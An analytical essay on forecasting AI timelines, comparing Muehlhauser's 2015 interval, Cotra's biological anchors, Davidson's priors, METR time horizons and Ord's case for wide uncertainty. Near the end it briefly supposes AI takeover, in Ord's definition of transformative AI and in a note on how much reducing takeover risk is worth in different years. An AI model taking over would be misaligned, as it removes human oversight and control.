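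The hardware method estimates when a fixed sum, such as $1,000, will buy enough computing, so it could not have captured the effect of AI companies spending far more than that. Grace had recommended finding out what organisations would pay for large, risky projects, and Ajeya Cotra later included growth in spending in a model for Open Philanthropy.

Only one disruption on the list has plainly happened, and it sped up AI progress. This shows that disruptions don't always cause delays, though one case doesn't prove that forecasters should expect more accelerations than delays. Another acceleration may follow if AI takes over AI research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which this would compress many years of progress into months.

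### Whether the missing trend now exists

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, now publishes something close to the software trend that Muehlhauser lacked. It measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, most of them in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds, and GPT-4 reached about four minutes in 2023.

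Time horizons have grown exponentially throughout, but the rate has changed. METR first estimated that they doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, puts growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It also forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. That slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported that month that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

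Someone who started from GPT-4's time horizon of four minutes and assumed it would double every seven months would have expected a time horizon of 27 hours in the spring of 2028. That error of about a year and a half is small compared with the seventy-year spread of the hardware forecasts.

Measuring the trend is becoming difficult. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so METR had to create longer ones. To test a horizon of a year in the same way, METR would have to pay people to work on single tasks for a year. Critics also doubt that the tasks are realistic enough. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* discusses this objection, but also quotes the AI Futures Project calling the benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

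The research group Epoch AI uses a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. According to *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares four measures, including the index, and finds a clear acceleration in several of them, starting around when the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check, because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the result.

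The trend in the Epoch index has been fairly regular within each period, though its points have no meaning outside the scale. A chess forecaster could extrapolate programs' ratings to estimate when they would reach Kasparov's, but nobody knows what score on the Epoch index would amount to human-level AI, or whether any would.

Time horizons are easier to interpret because they are measured in human working time. At the current pace, models would go from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours by the autumn of 2028. If the doubling time went back to seven months, they would reach it in mid-2030. Raising the threshold from a year to a forty-year career would add only about nineteen months at the current pace. Requiring more reliable work makes a similar difference. In February 2026 the best model had a horizon of 14.5 hours at 50% success but only about an hour at 80%, a gap of slightly less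 than four doublings, or fourteen months. As long as growth stays exponential, even large disagreements about the required level change the date by only a few years.

The greater uncertainty is how well time horizons on software tasks predict performance on other work. Muehlhauser's 2015 definition of high-level machine intelligence required a machine to match the median paid worker in 95% of occupations, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the cost. He expected that by the time a machine managed the last of these occupations, it would be vastly better than people at many of the others, and software could easily be one of those. METR found in November 2026 that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, which is some evidence of wider progress. But neither its time horizons nor Epoch's index measures whether a machine can nurse a patient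 or repair a boiler, and Muehlhauser's definition covers most such jobs.

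## How Open Philanthropy's later forecasts compare

Muehlhauser wrote that definition in October 2015, in his review for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It set the bar at 95% of the occupations listed by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which is higher than the "most human professions" that Müller and Bostrom had asked about.

He noted that other purposes call for other thresholds. Someone interested in unemployment might ask when machines will replace the median worker in 70% of occupations at the same cost as a human. Someone worried about losing control of AI might ask when machines will match a 90th-percentile worker, at any price, in only a few jobs, such as AI research, computer security and negotiation. These events could easily happen decades apart, and few forecasters had said which one they meant.

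### The 2015 interval and the ten-year prediction

Muehlhauser concluded that people knew "very little" about HLMI timelines. His own 70% confidence interval ran from 10 to 120 years, or from about 2025 to 2135. He called this interval unstable because he thought that if he forgot his answer and somebody asked him again, he might well say 15 to 90 years, which is about a third narrower.

We can roughly reconstruct a whole forecast from the interval if we assume that he left 15% on each side and that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The median is then about 2050, with a 43% chance of HLMI by 2043 and a 19% chance that it comes after 2113. Both are well below 70%, so the interval agrees with his 2013 claim about 30 and 100 years. If the interval is 15 to 90 years instead, the median moves only to 2052 and the two probabilities fall to 38% and 13%, so he was unsure mainly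 about the extremes.

On the same assumptions, he was about 85% sure of his "confident" prediction that HLMI would not arrive within ten years. The ten years ended in October 2025, and no machine was close to meeting his definition. Language models could write software by then, but no machine could cut hair or look after a toddler as well as the median person who does it for a living, and jobs like these make up far more than 5% of occupations. The generous cost limit made no difference, because nobody could buy such a machine at any price. His correct prediction is little evidence that the rest of his forecast was accurate, since anyone who thought AI was centuries away was also right.

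### Cotra's biological anchors

Muehlhauser also complained that almost no forecaster gave enough detail for a critic to dispute a particular number. Cotra (2020) provided that detail in *Draft report on AI timelines*, but warned that the conclusions were not yet Open Philanthropy's institutional view. Cotra asked when a developer could afford the computation needed to train a transformative AI model.

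According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, Cotra took the human brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough to produce general intelligence, and estimated that amount in six ways, which she called anchors. The table gives the median number of arithmetic operations that each anchor implies for training a model with 2020 methods, and the weight Cotra gave it.

| Anchor | Operations | Weight |
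|---|---|---|
| A human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| A brain-sized neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% |
| The same, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| The same, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% |
| A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| All the nervous systems in evolutionary history | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these is enough | | 10% |

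The horizon is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. For a model that predicts the next word, a second may be enough. Cotra's short horizons went up to about 17 minutes, the medium ones to 12 days and the long ones to 32 years. She considered the horizon the largest uncertainty in her forecasting model. For the evolutionary anchor, she assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm.

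Cotra then estimated when someone could afford the required computation. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Together, these trends multiply the effective computation a developer can afford by about 2.5 a year. A tenfold error in the requirement therefore shifts the date by only about two and a half years, or about four once spending reaches its limit, so a requirement that is uncertain by a factor of ten trillion can still produce a forecast measured in decades.

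The result was an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

Two years later, Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) moved her median to about 2040, with probabilities of 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her range also narrowed, as the time for her probability to rise from 10% to 60% fell from 32 years to 24. Her reasons included new evidence, such as benchmark progress that had outpaced forecasts, and a mistake in her earlier estimate, which had assumed that a dollar in 2020 bought only about a tenth of the computation it actually did.

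But part of the ten-year shift came from Cotra forecasting a less demanding milestone. She had originally pictured AI that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially in science. By 2022 she thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest.

### Davidson, Karnofsky and the change of target

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson left out almost everything specific to AI. He asked what someone should expect about AI timelines if they knew only how long researchers had been trying, how much effort they had put in, and that they had not yet succeeded. He called the answers "semi-informative priors". A prior is a probability assigned before looking at the detailed evidence.

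As Epoch AI explains in a review of timeline models, Davidson started from Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success after *n* failures at 1/(*n* + 2). For AI this has an absurd consequence, because it gives the researchers of 1956 a 50% chance of succeeding at their first attempt. Davidson allowed a much lower first-attempt probability *p*, which changes the rule to

1/(*n* + 1/*p*).

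If each year since 1956 counts as one attempt, Laplace's original rule gives a 20% chance of success between 2021 and 2036. Setting *p* to 1 in 300 reduces this to 4%. Davidson also counted attempts in researchers' working years, which gives recent decades more weight because the field has grown. His central estimates were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

This is better read as a starting point for someone who has not yet looked at what AI systems can do. As a complete forecast, it would exceed Muehlhauser's upper limit, since it leaves a probability of nearly 80% for the years after 2113.

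Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, estimated in *AI Timelines* (2021) that transformative AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about a 50% chance by 2060 and about a two-thirds chance by 2100. He had weighed Cotra's and Davidson's models, a survey of AI researchers, studies of economic growth and Muehlhauser's work on past forecasts. His figures are much closer to Cotra's than to Davidson's.

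Karnofsky's organisation had produced many of these reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be. He had commissioned outside reviews of several of them, but conceded that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular. He still thought it would be a mistake to wait for an expert consensus, because there was no field of experts on the question who might reach one.

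All three followed Muehlhauser's 2013 advice to decompose the problem, but transformative AI differs from his target. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, Cotra defined it as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster, so that output doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. A machine could meet Muehlhauser's definition of HLMI without doing this, for example if it cost 10,000 times a worker's wage and hardly anyone used it for ordinary work. AI could also transform the economy by speeding up research long before it could do 95% of jobs. Muehlhauser's reconstructed median and Cotra's first median are both 2050, but they refer to different events.

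### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021) argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that Cotra's method "would tell us very little about AGI arrival times at all". In his view, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how fast people learn to build AI, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. He argued that only the first follows a smooth curve, and that not knowing either of the others is enough to make the forecast unreliable. Nobody would use the brain's power consumption of about 20 watts to predict that of the first human-level AI.

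He cited Moravec as a precedent. In 1988 Moravec predicted that supercomputers would match his estimate of the brain's computing power by about 2010. They did in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected that Moravec had expected the large effects of AI sometime between 2010 and 2030, which makes the forecast look much better.

Yudkowsky also tested the assumption that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a task every two or three years. If this had held in the past, a programmer with the methods of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players a decade later, by using 8 to 16 times as much computing power, and he found that impossible to believe.

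Carl Shulman replied in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude, while human labour in AI had grown by only a few. He added that attempts to divide up the credit for progress tended to give more of it to hardware. He wrote that a forecaster should consider computing power, labour and time, but that computing power deserved "pride of place" because it had changed the most. Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher, answered that a steady supply of labour still produces better algorithms every year, and doubted that old methods could match new ones at any reasonable scale.

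Christiano had some evidence from chess, where a team with modern algorithms could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget. Modern hardware would have cut the cost by much more than a factor of 1,000, so hardware seems to have mattered more than algorithms. But algorithms seem to matter more for reaching the playing strength of 2015, because the old programs hardly improve when they get that much more computing power, so how much an algorithm saves depends on how hard the task is.

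Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* defends a more modest use of the model, as a soft upper limit on when transformative AI will arrive. Cotra had described one expensive route to it, and by the time developers can afford that route, they will probably have taken it or found a cheaper one. Yudkowsky, however, doubted that the expensive route would work at all.

### What the explicit models changed

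By early 2026 there was enough data to check Cotra's inputs. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander finds that she was close on spending and hardware prices but badly wrong on algorithms. She had assumed that they would become about 30% more efficient each year, and the later estimate was 200%. She had expected effective computation, which accounts for better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model had a median of 2043. With the newer growth rates, it gives about 2030.

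Cotra said she had spent the least time on this part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed for a fixed level of accuracy halved every 16 months, a gain of about 68% a year. She assumed a slower rate because she expected real tasks to be less tractable than a benchmark. Later research found that algorithms improved much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, the opposite of what she had expected. Christiano's chess comparison supported the same conclusion.

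Yudkowsky's criticism therefore looks half right. The forecast failed because nobody knew how fast algorithms would improve, one of the unknowns he had pointed to. But no new paradigm has replaced the large neural networks Cotra had in mind, and her basic picture of steady gains from more computation has held up well. The corrected date of 2030 is only weak evidence for the method, because the date's main appeal is that it matches what many forecasters already believe.

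The models did not narrow the overall uncertainty. Epoch AI reviewed five of them, and their probabilities of transformative or general AI by 2100 ranged from 15% to 88%. When its staff weighted the models by how much they trusted each, the combined forecast reached 10% in 2032 and 90% in 3022, a range of 990 years compared with Muehlhauser's 110. Cotra's own distribution was narrower, but it was too narrow at the early end, giving less than a 10% chance to AI arriving as early as many forecasters now expect. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, had warned of this problem. The model treated quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress as single known values, so its output could not reflect doubts about them.

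Open Philanthropy's later forecasts did give readers specific assumptions to dispute. Muehlhauser had found that when he changed someone's mind about one part of their reasoning, their date hardly ever moved, which made him suspect that the reasoning had not produced the date. In Cotra's model, one wrong number accounts for most of a twenty-year error, and anyone can replace it and see how the forecast changes.

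### How wide a forecast should be now

In early 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord restated the case for wide uncertainty in *Broad Timelines*, an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His interval ends in about 2126, nine years before Muehlhauser's, so the far end has hardly changed after eleven years of progress.

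Ord's main argument is that well-informed people still disagree. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI equivalent to a country full of geniuses would almost certainly exist by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, has a median forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord argues that anyone with a narrow forecast has to think it very unlikely that those who disagree see things more clearly.

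Forecasters known for short timelines often have wide distributions too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, thinks 2028 is the most likely single year for the arrival of AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gives only a 27% chance that it will exist by then. His median is 2030 and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. His forecast is wide but still concentrated on early dates, with about three quarters of the probability falling before 2037.

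In his 2021 essay, Yudkowsky objects to this kind of argument on the grounds that a wide distribution describes its owner's ignorance, and someone else may know more. The objection is fair up to a point, and it also applies to Muehlhauser's remark about "pretending to know too much." But a person who claims to know more should be able to show it, and AI forecasters' record of overconfidence is a reason to ask for that evidence.

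Ord focuses mostly on the implications for planning. He warns officials against picking whichever date in the range suits them. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't erupt. Waiting for certainty won't help either, because it will probably come too late to be of much use. So governments should do more to prepare for AI arriving early.

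People who already work on AI risk may have the opposite problem and neglect projects that take years to pay off, such as founding a research field or training students. Ord thinks a book needs about five years to have much effect, and he gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Plans for later dates also need to depend less on present conditions, because by 2035 the leading companies, the politicians in charge and even the main technology could all be different.

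Some researchers accept that the range is wide but still think most people should concentrate on short timelines, because the same effort does more good there. Few people are working on the problem now, the risks are probably greater if AI arrives quickly, and it is easier to plan for a world that resembles today's. They also expect preparations for an early arrival to be more useful if AI comes late than preparations for a late arrival would be if it comes early.

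The strength of this reply depends on how likely an early arrival is. Suppose that some work helps only if AI arrives within five years, and other work only if it arrives later. If the chance of arrival within five years is one in five, as Ord has it, the first kind is the better choice only if it does more than four times as much good when it helps as the second kind does when it helps. If the chance is 50%, any advantage is enough. Such probabilities can also change quickly. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes a shift from expecting slightly slower progress in 2026 than in 2025 to expecting considerably faster progress.

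Forethought's rough research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions whether the advantage exists for everyone. It compares full automation of AI research in 2027, 2035 and 2045. It estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30 to 50% more valuable if automation came in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because a very fast transition could leave a few people with most of the power. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

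Experienced researchers who can start at once may well manage that, but donors probably can't, because new organisations need time before they can spend large sums well. The note therefore favours timelines of 2 to 10 years for work against takeover, with researchers towards the short end and donors towards the long end. For work that would improve a future in which humans stay in control, it favours timelines of more than 10 years.
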